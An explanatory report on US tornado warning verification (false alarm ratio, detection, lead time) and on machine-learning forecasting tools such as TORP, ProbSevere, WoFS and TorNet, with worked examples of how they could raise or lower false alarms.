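# AI-Assisted Tornado Warnings, False Alarms and Public Complacency

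## What is a tornado warning, and when does it count as a false alarm?

A tornado warning is an alert that a tornado is occurring or imminent in a mapped area, with advice to take shelter at once. In the United States, the National Weather Service (NWS) issues about 3,000 a year. A warning counts as a false alarm if no confirmed tornado appears inside the mapped area while the warning is in force, and roughly seven in ten are false alarms. Over the past decade, researchers have built machine-learning tools that estimate the chance of a tornado from radar and forecast data, and forecasters have begun to consult them when deciding whether to issue a warning. These tools could prevent some false alarms, but they could also cause more. People who have repeatedly sheltered for nothing could then stop taking shelter, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

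How common false alarms seem depends on how they are counted, and the official count differs quite a lot from what a family in the warned area would remember.

### From storm to siren

The earliest alert, a tornado watch, usually comes hours ahead of any tornado. Forecasters at the Storm Prediction Center, a national NWS office in Oklahoma, study observations and batches of computer forecasts for the whole country, and issue a watch when conditions favour several tornadoes or a single intense one. People under a watch need only stay alert. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tornadoes* (2025), a watch typically lasts six to eight hours, and the center aims to issue it at least two hours before the first tornado.

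Each warning comes from one of 122 local forecast offices, where a forecaster watches Doppler radar. The radar measures how fast rain, hail and debris are moving toward or away from the antenna. Fast inbound motion right beside fast outbound motion means rotation, and meteorologists call a very tight, intense patch of it a tornadic vortex signature. Rotation is only indirect evidence of a tornado, because many rotating storms never produce one and the radar beam climbs as it travels, passing well above the ground by the time it reaches a distant storm. A storm spotter's report or a debris signature (radar echoes from wreckage in the air) can confirm a tornado, but by then it is already on the ground.

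Forecasters also weigh their knowledge of how storms evolve, the people and buildings in the path, and even "gut or instinct", according to Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*. The decision is yes or no, and the standard warning does not include a probability.

Until 1 October 2007, a tornado warning covered whole counties. Forecasters now outline the storm's likely path instead, so a warning may cover only one corner of a county. The text gives the area, the period in which the warning is valid, the hazard and what to do. For most people that means sheltering where they are, but people in cars or mobile homes should find sturdier shelter. If a dangerous tornado is already on the ground and heading for a populated place, forecasters can escalate the warning to a tornado emergency, their most serious alert.

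The message then travels by many routes at once. *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the NWS's parent agency, describes a central hub that feeds Wireless Emergency Alerts on mobile phones, the Emergency Alert System on television and radio, and NOAA's weather radio network. Local governments sound the outdoor sirens, and apps, broadcasters and neighbours also pass the warning on. The hub is a weak point. According to Talk Radio 1190's *Weather Warnings Delayed By Software Glitch Amid Deadly Midwest Storms* (2026), a software fault delayed warnings, except on weather radio, as deadly storms crossed the Midwest in August 2026. The delays reached 20 minutes, which is longer than the notice most tornado warnings give.

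### Hits, misses and false alarms

After the storm, NWS staff compare each warning with spotter reports and damage surveys. Every case falls into one cell of a two-by-two table. The table below uses invented numbers for 1,000 rotating storms, 50 of which produced a tornado, but its ratios are close to the American record.

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 30 hits | 70 false alarms |
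| **No warning** | 20 misses | 880 correct silences |

The usual measures are all calculated from these four numbers and the times of the warnings and tornadoes. Suppose the 30 hits had an average lead time of 14 minutes.

| Measure | What it divides | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of detection | Hits by all tornadoes | 30 ÷ 50 | 60% |
| False alarm ratio | False alarms by all warnings | 70 ÷ 100 | 70% |
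| Success ratio | Hits by all warnings | 30 ÷ 100 | 30% |
| False positive rate | False alarms by all cases without a tornado | 70 ÷ 950 | 7.4% |
| Average lead time | Minutes of notice by all tornadoes, with misses as zero | (30 × 14) ÷ 50 | 8.4 minutes |

The false alarm ratio and the false positive rate are easy to confuse. Suppose an analyst adds to the table 9,050 harmless showers that correctly received no warning. The false positive rate drops from 7.4% to 0.7%, but the false alarm ratio stays at 70% because the warnings have not changed. A developer can therefore report a tiny false positive rate for a tool whose alerts are mostly wrong. The NWS does not use the false positive rate as a target, and would struggle to, because nobody can count the occasions when there was neither a warning nor a tornado. The Department of Commerce's *Discontinued or Changed Performance* adds to the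 confusion by labeling its tornado measure a "false alarm rate". The safest way to tell which measure a figure reports is to check its denominator.

Each decision to issue a warning depends on the estimated probability of a tornado, whether a program computes it or a forecaster judges it. The warning threshold is the probability above which an office issues a warning. Lowering it means that some tornadoes that would have been missed get a warning, but it also adds false alarms. Forecasts are calibrated when their probabilities match how often tornadoes happen, so that about 30% of storms given a 30% chance produce one. If the forecasts are calibrated and the storms that draw a warning average 30%, the false alarm ratio will be about 70% even though no one has made a mistake. A high ratio may mean that the forecasts are poor, or that forecasters think a 30% chance of a tornado is enough reason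 for people to take shelter.

### The official goals and the record

Federal law requires agencies to publish performance goals. For tornado warnings, the NWS currently aims for a probability of detection of at least 72%, an average lead time of at least 13 minutes and a false alarm ratio of at most 71%. The false alarm target is not demanding, since an office can meet it even if seven in ten of its warnings are false alarms. Canada's detection target is lower. The Northern Tornadoes Project's *2025 Tornado Warning Performance Assessment* (2025) gives the Canadian targets as detecting at least half of tornadoes and providing ten minutes' notice 60% of the time.

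*Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) found that the NWS met its false-alarm goal in nine of the 12 fiscal years through 2022 but consistently missed its goals for detection and lead time. The Commerce Department's inspector general commissioned the evaluation from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research organisation. NOAA's public data series, *Severe weather warnings tornadoes* (2024), includes years with detection scores of 57%, 58% and 61% against the 72% target. The pattern may partly reflect forecasters' greater reluctance to warn after 2011, which would reduce both false alarms and detections, but the evaluators could not establish the cause.

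National averages also hide differences between local offices and between weak and strong tornadoes. Bewley and colleagues found wide gaps between offices on all three measures, even where tornadoes are about equally common. They could not say why, though experience, training and staffing are obvious possible reasons. The NWS rates tornadoes from 0 to 5 on the Enhanced Fujita (EF) scale, which estimates wind speed from damage. Only about 44 of some 1,400 tornadoes a year are rated EF3 or higher. The NWS has met the lead-time goal for these since 2008, but weaker tornadoes lower the average.

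The NWS calculates lead time differently from how it describes it. NOAA's *Severe weather warnings for tornadoes* (2024) defines lead time as the gap between the warning and the tornado. Since 2008, however, the NWS has divided each tornado's life into one-minute segments, scored each one separately and averaged the scores. Bewley and colleagues give the example of a tornado in the Dallas–Fort Worth region on 13 December 2022. It was on the ground for 16 minutes, and the warning went out seven minutes after touchdown, so the lead time was zero by the public definition, but the official figure was 2.65 minutes.

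The average can be reconstructed from the 17 segments marked by minutes 0 to 16. The seven before the warning score 0, and the other ten score 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, because people in the path at minute 16 had nine minutes' notice. The scores add up to 45, and dividing by 17 gives 2.65 minutes.

Counting this way has some justification, because people at the far end of a long track do get more time. But it also credits the NWS for something the agency does not control. According to IDA's *Tracking Tornado Forecasting and Warning Performance* (2025), a longer-lasting tornado raises the average even if the warning came no earlier. When the warning precedes touchdown, each extra minute on the ground adds half a minute to the score. Bewley and colleagues found that the official method gave a lead time 12%, or 0.85 minutes, longer than the public definition would. Those two numbers imply an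 average of about seven minutes before touchdown (with unwarned tornadoes counting as zero), or roughly half the goal.

Newer accuracy figures are scarce. In the presentation *From Vision to Value*, NWS director Graham (2026) counts 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025. If the false alarm ratio stayed near 70%, about 2,100 of them were false alarms. That estimate is quite uncertain, because Graham's total doesn't measure accuracy and the evaluators' data stop at fiscal year 2022.

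Forecasters faced several complaints about missed tornadoes in 2026. Morris (2026), in *Kansas and Missouri are surprised by tornadoes after weather service cuts*, reported that two outbreaks had caught forecasters off guard after the NWS lost hundreds of employees. In October, after storms in the Southwest, Gerard (2026), in *Southwest severe weather outbreak raises concerns about NWS warnings*, relayed examples that included a clear debris signature in New Mexico with no warning in force. Gerard, a meteorologist, does not think the recent budget and staffing cuts are specifically to blame. These individual cases cannot show whether the national detection rate has changed.

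### What a household sees

Even when a warning verifies, the tornado usually misses any given house in the warned area. Suppose, using invented but ordinary numbers, that a warning covers 200 square miles and a tornado 300 yards wide stays on the ground for five miles. Its path covers about 0.85 square miles, less than half of one percent of the warned area. If homes are spread evenly, the tornado misses more than 99 in 100 of them. Since only about three warnings in ten verify, a given house would be struck in roughly one warning out of 800.

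Paul Markowski, who heads the meteorology department at Penn State, told Pittsburgh's Public Source in 2026 that about 80% of tornado warnings end up as false alarms for the people who receive them. That is above the official false alarm ratio but far below the rate that would result from counting a warning as false for everyone outside the tornado's path, so he is presumably treating a warning as correct if a tornado struck nearby. People probably do the same when the news shows damage two miles away.

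Some official false alarms may have been real tornadoes. Verification relies on spotters and damage, so a brief tornado that crosses empty pasture at night may go unrecorded. Carlson notes in a student paper that the Storm Prediction Center's database also contains errors and draws on reports from both trained and untrained people. Holiday, Brooks and colleagues analyzed warnings from 2018 and found proportionally fewer false alarms in densely populated areas than in sparsely populated ones. They read this as a sign that population affects the decision to warn. Unrecorded rural tornadoes would produce the same pattern, and the comparison alone cannot separate the two explanations.

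The official rule also counts near misses as false alarms, such as when a tornado touches down a mile outside the warned area or five minutes after the warning expires, or when a funnel cloud never reaches the ground. Lindsey Barnes and colleagues argued in 2007 that a two-by-two table is too crude for these cases, and that evaluators should distinguish close calls from warnings with no threat behind them. This matters for complacency, because someone who watched a funnel pass to the north has little reason to conclude that forecasters warn without cause.

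There is no official count of how many false alarms are close calls, but another student paper, by Bohlmann, gives some indication. Bohlmann matched warnings to individual storms during tornado outbreaks and found that most false alarms came after a storm had already produced its first tornado, either between tornadoes or after the last one. The first warning on each storm was very rarely false. These findings may not apply to ordinary days, because conditions during outbreaks are unusually favorable for tornadoes.

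People under a warning may never learn whether it counted as a false alarm. Trainor and colleagues note that there is no official or informal mechanism for telling the public that a warning was a false alarm, or why, and that the NWS does not actively tell the public its yearly false alarm ratios. Residents judge from what they saw, what they heard on the news and their own idea of a false alarm, and they disagree widely about what the term means.

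## Which machine-learning tools help forecasters predict tornadoes?

Even the high-resolution weather models that forecasters use for severe storms cannot simulate an individual tornado, only the thunderstorm around it. Most machine-learning tools instead estimate the probability of a tornado from radar data or model output. Developers train them on thousands of past storms, labeled by whether they produced a tornado. The tools differ mainly in how far ahead they forecast. A forecast made days ahead can cover only a broad region, while a program that works on live radar can estimate the probability for a single patch of rotation. Forecasters base the decision to warn mostly on live radar, but the longer-range tools can inform earlier outlooks and watches.

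### Days ahead

Before it issues any watch, the Storm Prediction Center publishes outlooks, maps of the chance of a tornado within 25 miles of any point during a 24-hour period. *Lessons Learned from the Development and Implementation of AI Forecast Guidance* (Harrison, Jirak and Marsh, 2026) reports that the center has put several machine-learning models into operation to help predict and detect tornadoes, severe wind, hail and wildfires. It adds that several problems in moving these models out of research may have slowed forecasters' adoption of them.

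The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), a federally funded laboratory, runs two systems. One is a neural network that searches the output of high-resolution weather models for storm patterns and gives separate chances of tornadoes, hail and damaging wind over the next 48 hours. NCAR has published the network's forecasts since 2020. Some NWS forecasters now use them often, according to Snider's *Identifying severe weather hazards further in the future with AI* (2026).

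NCAR's newer, experimental system forecasts severe weather up to a week ahead. It replaces the traditional weather model with AI models that learn from past weather how the atmosphere tends to change and can produce a forecast in minutes rather than hours. A second AI program then converts that forecast into a chance of severe weather. The longer-range forecast is less specific, giving only the chance that some severe hazard will occur. A day with large hail and no tornado would count as a success, so the system's record does not measure tornado false alarms.

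AI weather models forecast large-scale patterns three to seven days ahead better than traditional models do, Snider reports, but the storms that produce tornadoes are small. Most of the global models use a grid of a quarter of a degree (roughly 17 miles from north to south), so a whole thunderstorm can fit inside one grid box. *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Weather Models in Reproducing Mesoscale Tornado-Favorable Convective Environments* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three of them, Pangu-Weather, FengWu and FuXi, forecast the conditions around ten strong Oklahoma tornadoes between 2013 and 2025, from one to seven days ahead. Pangu-Weather did well on helicity, a measure of how readily changes in wind with height will make a storm rotate. FuXi did well on several measures of heat and moisture but exaggerated some of them. All three models lost extreme values and spatial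 detail in longer-range forecasts.

That smoothing matters a lot for tornadoes because forecasters look for places where several ingredients are extreme at once. One common index, the significant tornado parameter, multiplies four of them together. In the version that Luo and colleagues used, it is

STP = (CAPE ÷ 1500) × ((2000 − cloud base) ÷ 1000) × (helicity ÷ 100) × (shear ÷ 20)

where CAPE is the energy available to rising air in joules per kilogram, cloud base is in metres, and shear is the difference in wind between the ground and six kilometres up, in metres per second. With a CAPE of 3,000, a cloud base of 1,000 metres, a helicity of 200 and a shear of 30, the index is 2 × 1 × 2 × 1.5, or 6. If smoothing lowers each of the four factors by only 10%, the index drops to about 3.9, a loss of a third.

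Earlier work suggests the same. Hua and colleagues evaluated Pangu-Weather in 2025 on about 3,000 American tornadoes, though only 24 hours ahead, and Luo and colleagues consider the loss of extremes a common finding in the research. One limit of Luo and colleagues' own test is that it compared the models with reanalysis (a reconstruction of past weather on the same coarse grid) instead of direct observations. Another is that all ten cases had a strong tornado, so the study cannot show how often the models forecast equally dangerous conditions on days without tornadoes.

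NOAA already uses this kind of model for general forecasting. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reports that the agency's AI global forecast system uses Google DeepMind's technology as its framework.

### Language models as forecasters

Another approach is to give a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, the maps a human forecaster would use and have it draw the outlook. *AgentCaster* (Chen, 2025) is a benchmark that tests this on 40 days in March and April 2025. For each day, a model could request any of 145 types of hourly forecast map and up to 50 soundings, which are vertical profiles of temperature, moisture and wind. It then drew nested areas of tornado risk, from 2% to 60%, for the period 12 to 36 hours ahead. Chen compared the results with the Storm Prediction Center's outlooks.

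The human forecasters did much better than the language models, which tended to predict too much risk and put it in the wrong places. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the models had only a single computer forecast made overnight, while the center's staff also had observations and other forecasts. The gap may also be smaller now, because Chen tested models whose training data ended before March 2025 and language models have improved a lot since then.

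The main score, TornadoBench, measures how well the forecast areas match the areas where tornadoes happened. For each level of risk, it divides the area where the two overlap by the total area they cover, then averages the results for the day. On a quiet day, one without significant tornado risk, a model scores 1 for drawing nothing and 0 for drawing anything. The benchmark then weights each day by its highest actual risk level, so a 30% day counts 30 times as much as a quiet one. Of the 40 days, 22 were quiet and three reached 30%. Those three days therefore carry 44% of the total weight and the quiet days only 11%, so a model could raise a false alarm on every quiet day and lose little.

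Chen therefore added two measures of false alarms, partly out of concern that false alarms make the public complacent. The simple one records how often a model drew a risk area on a quiet day. The harder one also covers days when tornadoes occurred but the forecast missed the area entirely, and it sets the penalty at the highest risk level the model drew. Suppose a model wrongly draws a 2% area on ten days and a 30% area on one. Its penalties add up to 50, with 30 coming from the single 30% mistake, and dividing by 40 days gives a score of 1.25.

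Neither measure is equivalent to the false alarm ratio for warnings. A 2% outlook means that a tornado near any given point is very unlikely, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who draws a small 2% area will usually see no tornado there. The simple measure counts that as a failure, but it still allows a fair comparison between models and people because Chen scored both the same way.

### Hours ahead

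The main tool for the hours before a storm is the Warn-on-Forecast System (WoFS), a physics-based weather model that machine learning only supplements. The National Severe Storms Laboratory (NSSL), a NOAA research centre in Oklahoma, designed it to forecast individual storms. WoFS takes in new radar and satellite data every 15 minutes and produces 18 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. If nine of the 18 develop strong rotation over the same county, forecasters can estimate the chance of strong rotation there at roughly 50%.

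The best-known success came in March 2025, when forecasters with WoFS guidance alerted first responders in Carter County, Missouri, more than two hours before an EF3 tornado, according to NSSL's *2025 in a Flash* (2026). Tornado warnings typically give minutes of notice, but this was an early message to officials rather than a tornado warning. NSSL also picked the case to illustrate what the system can do. Judging the system's effect on false alarms would require knowing how often equally strong signals were not followed by a tornado.

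Machine learning has made this kind of forecast much faster. WoFS needs thousands of processor cores and about 30 minutes to produce a six-hour forecast, and a storm can change completely in that time. According to Erickson, McGovern and Hill (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Probabilistic Nowcasting of Radar Reflectivity in Tornadic Storms*, a neural network called WoFSCast produces a two-hour forecast in 30 to 40 seconds on one graphics chip. Its developers trained it to imitate WoFS, and it earned similar accuracy ratings in NOAA's 2025 tests. WoFSCast can also copy WoFS's mistakes, so its speed alone does not mean fewer false alarms.

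NOAA's HRRR-Cast similarly imitates the agency's main short-range model for the whole country. Geddes, Bukvich and colleagues (2025) report in *Fiscal Year 2025 NOAA Annual Transition Report* that a full run takes about seven minutes. By March 2026, its forecasts of rain and radar echoes were about as good as the original's, though that comparison did not test tornado prediction.

Researchers at the University of Oklahoma have also combined WoFS with two of the radar-based tools described below, ProbSevere and TORP. The combined product, WoFS-PHI, updates every five minutes and gives probabilities that move with each storm.

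### Minutes ahead: ProbSevere

ProbSevere estimates the chance that a storm will produce severe wind, hail or a tornado. Its tornado component, ProbTor, updates every two minutes and covers the next 60 minutes. It combines radar measurements of rotation, the lightning flash rate and weather-model data on the air around the storm.

Version 2 uses a naive Bayes classifier, which starts from how common tornadoes are and adjusts that figure for each piece of evidence. Suppose 2% of storms produce a tornado, so the odds are 1 to 49. If strong rotation is ten times as common in storms with tornadoes as in other storms, the odds become 10 to 49. If a moist, windy environment is four times as common, they become 40 to 49, or about 45%. The method is called "naive" because it treats the pieces of evidence as unrelated. But storms in moist, windy environments are more likely to rotate, so the calculation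 may count some of the same evidence twice and overstate the chance of a tornado.

ProbTor outlines storms by the strength of their radar echoes, whether or not the storms rotate. In a long line of storms, one probability may therefore cover a large area, and the forecaster still has to find where in the line a tornado could form.

### Minutes ahead: TORP, step by step

TORP, the Tornado Probability Algorithm, works on individual patches of rotation. Sandmæl, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *The Tornado Probability Algorithm*, developed it to replace the radar network's existing detection program, which dates from the late 1990s. The older program compares wind speeds in neighbouring radar pixels against fixed limits and marks either a tornado or nothing. TORP gives a probability, in five steps:

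1. It takes the radar's lowest sweep, normally tilted half a degree above the horizon, and calculates azimuthal shear, which is how sharply the wind toward or away from the radar changes from one side of a point to the other. It marks every patch above 0.006 per second, equivalent to a change of 6 metres per second (13 mph) over one kilometre.
2. It discards patches smaller than four radar pixels, those more than 160 km from the radar, and those without enough rain or hail nearby, since they are probably noise. It merges patches that lie very close together.
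3. It reads the radar data within 2.5 km of the strongest rotation and summarises them in 62 numbers. Examples are the maximum shear, the strength of the echoes, and measurements that reveal airborne debris.
4. It passes those numbers to a random forest, which returns the probability of a tornado in less than a tenth of a second.
5. It matches each patch with the same patch in earlier sweeps, so the forecaster can see whether the probability is rising or falling.

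A random forest is a collection of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no comparisons, such as whether the maximum shear is above 0.013, that ends at a point called a leaf. Each leaf gives the percentage of past cases reaching it that had a tornado. In the part of a tree that Sandmæl and colleagues show as an example, one leaf gives 40% and another 96.3%. A single tree tends to fit chance patterns in its training data, so TORP builds 500 trees, each from a different random sample, and averages their percentages. If half the trees gave 40% and half gave 96%, TORP would report 68%.

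The developers trained the forest on 166,145 cases from 2011 to 2016, of which 10.4% involved a tornado. An early version gave high probabilities to patches of noise in the wind data. The developers added those mistakes to the training data as examples without a tornado and retrained the forest. For the final test they used 257,097 cases from 2017 and 2018, which were not used in training.

When a probability of at least 50% counted as a tornado prediction, TORP made 20,155 predictions in the test and 9,999 were right, a false alarm ratio of 50%. It detected 57% of the tornado cases. In a smaller comparison, the older program detected only 17% and had a false alarm ratio of 72%. TORP did far worse in the western United States, where it detected 17% of tornado cases and had a false alarm ratio of 85%. Few tornadoes occur there, so TORP had only 186 western examples to learn from.

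TORP's percentages match the real frequency of tornadoes only above about 55%, so lower figures are better read as scores than as probabilities. One probable reason is that the developers gave the rare tornado cases extra weight in training, which helps a random forest recognise them but inflates its probabilities.

### Why TORP's 50% is not comparable with the official 70%

Sandmæl and colleagues caution that TORP's false alarm ratio is not directly comparable to the roughly 70% for official warnings, so a lower ratio does not show that the program is better than the forecasters.

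The two figures count different things. TORP's test counts individual moments on radar, while the official ratio counts warnings, which each last for a period of time. If a storm rotates strongly for half an hour without producing a tornado, and radar scans it every five minutes, TORP could record six false alarms, while a forecaster who issued one warning would record one.

TORP's test also measures only whether it can identify a tornado already in progress, whereas a warning is a forecast and succeeds if a tornado forms ten minutes later. Sandmæl and colleagues examined the five worst false alarms in one part of the test and found that two of the storms produced a tornado within three to ten minutes, so warnings on those two would have been correct.

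TORP's false alarm ratio also depends on which storms are in the test. The developers drew their test cases from times and places near reports of severe weather, but in daily use the program would also process many storms with no reports. In a second test, they kept only storms with a severe weather report and left out harmless storms within an hour of a tornado. With the same program and threshold, the false alarm ratio fell from 50% to 17%.

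Holiday and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison by testing TORP against 1,722 warnings that forecasters issued in 2018, before they had TORP. With a threshold of 40%, TORP's false alarm ratio on those storms was a little under 60%. But the sample contains only storms that forecasters considered dangerous enough to warn about, so it does not show how TORP would have performed on other storms.

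### Neural networks that read radar images

TORP's forest receives 62 summary numbers for each patch of rotation, not the radar image. It therefore treats two storms with the same numbers identically, even if their rain, wind and debris are arranged quite differently. A convolutional neural network takes the image itself and slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across it. Each filter responds to a particular local pattern, such as inbound wind beside outbound wind. Later layers combine those responses into larger patterns, and the last layer turns them into a probability. Training sets the filters, adjusting them until the network's outputs fit the labelled examples.

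Training a neural network to detect tornadoes takes many examples, and until recently researchers had no large public collection of them. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has released one, called TorNet. Prothmann, Gadepally and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force*, describe more than 200,000 radar samples from nine years of data. Each sample contains several kinds of radar measurement at two tilts and at four moments five minutes apart, so a network can use both a storm's shape and how it is changing. The collection deliberately includes storms that look tornadic on radar but had no confirmed tornado, because these are the most likely to cause false alarms.

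The team also trained a network on TorNet as a starting point for others. Prothmann and colleagues report that it detected tornadoes more accurately than traditional operational algorithms. They give no false alarm ratio, so it is unclear whether forecasters would see fewer false alarms. Unrecorded tornadoes make the official false alarm count less reliable, and they also affect the labels in TorNet and in TORP's data. Sandmæl and colleagues cite an estimate that 45% of tornadoes in one study area went unreported.

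Erickson and colleagues use a neural network to predict what the radar picture will look like over the next 30 minutes, which takes about one second. Fifteen minutes ahead, it was slightly more accurate than NOAA's main short-range model, scoring 0.73 against 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They trained it only on storms that had just produced a tornado, so it could help a forecaster judge where such a storm is going, but it was not built to indicate whether a tornado will form.

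### What is in use at the end of 2026

Many of these tools have not reached routine use. The table gives the latest published status of each.

| Tool | How far ahead | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCAR medium-range system | Up to 7 days | Chance of any severe hazard | Experimental |
| NCAR 48-hour system | Up to 48 hours | Separate chances of tornado, hail and wind | Public since 2020; some NWS forecasters use it often |
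| Storm Prediction Center models | Varies | Guidance on tornadoes, wind, hail and wildfires | In operation |
| HRRR-Cast | Hours | Fast national storm forecast | Real-time demonstration |
| WoFS | Up to 6 hours | 18 forecasts of individual storms | NWS demonstration |
| WoFSCast | Up to 2 hours | Fast imitation of WoFS | Experimental |
| ProbSevere | Up to 60 minutes | Chance of a tornado from each storm | In operation |
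| TORP | Present moment | Chance of a tornado in each patch of rotation | Available to NWS forecasters in real time |
| Networks trained on TorNet | Present moment | Likelihood of a tornado in a radar image | Research |
| AgentCaster | 12 to 36 hours | Test of language models | Research |

WoFS is the furthest along of the experimental systems. Its NWS demonstration began in October 2024 and had provided more than 100 days of forecasts by April 2026. National forecast centres choose where and when it runs, based on whether their own outlooks meet certain criteria, so an office may not have it on a day that looked harmless in the morning.

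The University of Oklahoma (2025), which helped develop TORP, states that forecasters have used its probabilities in real warning decisions, but does not report how often or with what result. Forecasters who tried TORP in a 2021 experiment reviewed it favorably.

These tools can find rotation, estimate probabilities, follow storms and alert forecasters to the worst ones, but a person at the local office still decides whether to issue a tornado warning and outlines the area it covers.

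However, software filters out some storms before a forecaster is involved. TORP assigns no probability to a storm below its rotation limit unless a forecaster clicks on it, and about 8% of the radar samples with a tornado in progress fell below that limit. Close to the radar, where stray echoes are common, it also hides any patch with a probability under 30%. A forecaster who watched only TORP's display could therefore miss a tornado because TORP never showed it.

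## How could these tools produce more false alarms, or fewer?

An AI tool can change the number of false alarms by helping forecasters tell storms that will produce tornadoes from those that won't, or by changing how much evidence they want before they issue a warning. The false alarm ratio reflects both effects. If it falls after an office adopts a new tool, forecasters may have become better at recognising tornadoes, or they may just be issuing fewer warnings and missing more tornadoes.

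### Accuracy and threshold

Signal detection theory separates these effects. It treats everything a forecaster knows about a storm as a single score for the strength of the evidence. Storms that produce a tornado tend to score higher than storms that don't, but the two groups overlap. In the simplest version, the two groups' scores form bell curves of equal width, and d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0 the score can't distinguish the two groups, and the overlap shrinks as d′ grows.

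The warning threshold is a point on the same scale. Forecasters can move it whenever they like, but only better radar, science, training or software can increase d′.

In this made-up example, 200 of 10,000 rotating storms produce a tornado. The table compares a model, the same model with a lower threshold, and a more accurate model.

| | Probability of detection | False positive rate | Hits | False alarms | False alarm ratio |
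|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80% | 5% | 160 | 490 | 75% |
| Same model, lower threshold | 90% | 8% | 180 | 784 | 81% |
| More accurate model | 80% | 2% | 160 | 196 | 55% |

Lowering the threshold catches 20 more tornadoes but adds 294 false alarms, about 15 for each extra tornado. The more accurate model removes 294 false alarms without missing any more tornadoes. It wrongly flags only 2% of harmless storms, but more than half of its warnings are still false because there are 49 harmless storms for every one that produces a tornado.

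The false alarm ratio therefore depends a lot on the weather, even when the model and threshold stay the same. On a quiet day, when only one storm in 200 produces a tornado, the original model's ratio would be 93%. In an outbreak, when one storm in ten produces a tornado, it would be 36%.

### What happened in 2012

In the United States, both the accuracy of tornado warnings and the threshold for issuing them have changed. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, analysed the warnings from 1986 to 2016. The official scoring method changed during that time, so they applied one rule throughout and counted a tornado as detected only if the warning came before it formed. By that rule, forecasters detected 26% of tornadoes in 1986 and 70% in 2011.

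Part of that rise came from better accuracy. Brooks and Correia found that d′ increased in the early 1990s, most likely because of new Doppler radars, and again in the early 2000s. But in the late 1990s, d′ stayed about the same while detection kept climbing, which suggests that forecasters were warning on weaker evidence. Warnings issued before a tornado came about 19 minutes ahead on average throughout the period. The official average at the time counted unwarned tornadoes as zero minutes, so it rose from about 5 minutes (26% of 19) to 13 (70% of 19) only because forecasters warned of more tornadoes.

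In 2012 the NWS cut the usual length of a warning from 45 minutes to 30, and average notice fell to under 16 minutes. The false alarm ratio fell, but so did the detection rate, which dropped to about 50% during 2013 to 2016, mostly because forecasters missed more of the weakest tornadoes.

Brooks and Correia conclude that forecasters raised their threshold for issuing tornado warnings, probably in response to calls for fewer false alarms after the Joplin, Missouri, tornado of May 2011. Their estimate of d′, which measures skill separately from the threshold, hardly changed. Severe thunderstorm warnings, which had not faced the same pressure, showed little or no change in performance in 2012. The mix of weak and strong tornadoes was similar before and after 2012 and explains less than a tenth of the drop in detection.

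*Analyzing Tornado Warning Performance during Individual Storm Life Cycles* (Chamberlain, Flournoy and colleagues, 2023) attributes the drop in false alarms to the shorter warnings. But a shorter warning gives a tornado less time to appear, which should, if anything, raise the false alarm ratio. A higher threshold for issuing warnings seems the better explanation for that part of the change.

The model also estimates how much detection forecasters lose by raising the warning threshold. The estimate depends on the share of the storms forecasters seriously considered that went on to produce a tornado. Nobody has that figure, so Brooks and Correia assumed 10%, which puts d′ between about 1 and 1.35 just before 2012. With a d′ of 1.2 and 1,000 storms, 100 of them tornadic, a threshold low enough to detect 70 tornadoes also flags about 225 storms that produce no tornado, for a false alarm ratio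 of 76%. Raising the threshold until forecasters detect only 50 tornadoes reduces the false alarms to about 103 and the ratio to 67%, so detection falls by 20 percentage points and the false alarm ratio by nine. Brooks (2020) says in a set of slides that, for rare events, the probability of detection is sensitive to changes like these while the false alarm ratio is not.

Glahn (2005), of the NWS, criticised an earlier version of this analysis. Nobody counts the times when forecasters were right not to issue a warning, so the 10% is a guess. What counts as a difficult case could also have changed over the years, which would look like a change in threshold. Glahn adds that staff search harder for damage where they expected a tornado, so better record-keeping may account for some of the improvement in the scores.

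The first of these objections doesn't overturn the conclusion about 2012, which can be checked without the missing number. The critical success index divides hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, and leaves out the times when forecasters correctly issued no warning. This example uses 1,000 tornadoes and round figures close to the record. With 70% detection and a false alarm ratio of 75%, there are 700 hits, 300 misses and 2,100 false alarms, which gives an index of 0.23. With 50% detection and a ratio of 70%, there are 500 hits, 500 misses and about 1,170 false alarms, which also gives 0.23. Forecasters avoided about 930 false alarms but missed 200 more tornadoes, with no overall gain in skill.

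An AI tool could cause a similar shift without anyone deciding on it. Sandmæl and colleagues suggest, for instance, that TORP's display could hide probabilities below 20% by default. That setting, or a colour change at 50%, could become an office's threshold because it affects which storms forecasters look at.

### Inflated probabilities

Rare events cause problems in training as well as in use. If one case in ten has a tornado, a model can be right 90% of the time by never predicting one, so developers often give the tornado cases extra weight, as TORP's developers did. Tornadoes occurred in 10.4% of the training cases, so giving the two groups equal weight makes each tornado case count 8.6 times as much as a case without one.

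In the simplest situation, that multiplies the odds of a tornado by 8.6. A storm with a true chance of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, which become 8.6 to 9, so the model gives a probability of 49%. TORP's errors do not follow this formula exactly, since only its probabilities below about 55% are too high. But a forecaster who takes a 40% probability literally will see fewer tornadoes than expected.

This inflation adds false alarms when people set a threshold as if the model's figure were a true probability. It doesn't necessarily make the model worse at ranking storms from least to most dangerous.

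The mix of storms also affected the false alarm ratio in TORP's own test. The program wrongly flagged only 10,156 of 239,465 cases without a tornado, or 4.2%, but its false alarm ratio was 50% because tornadoes made up only 6.9% of the cases. If they had made up 2%, with everything else the same, the ratio would have been 79%.

### Bad data and unfamiliar storms

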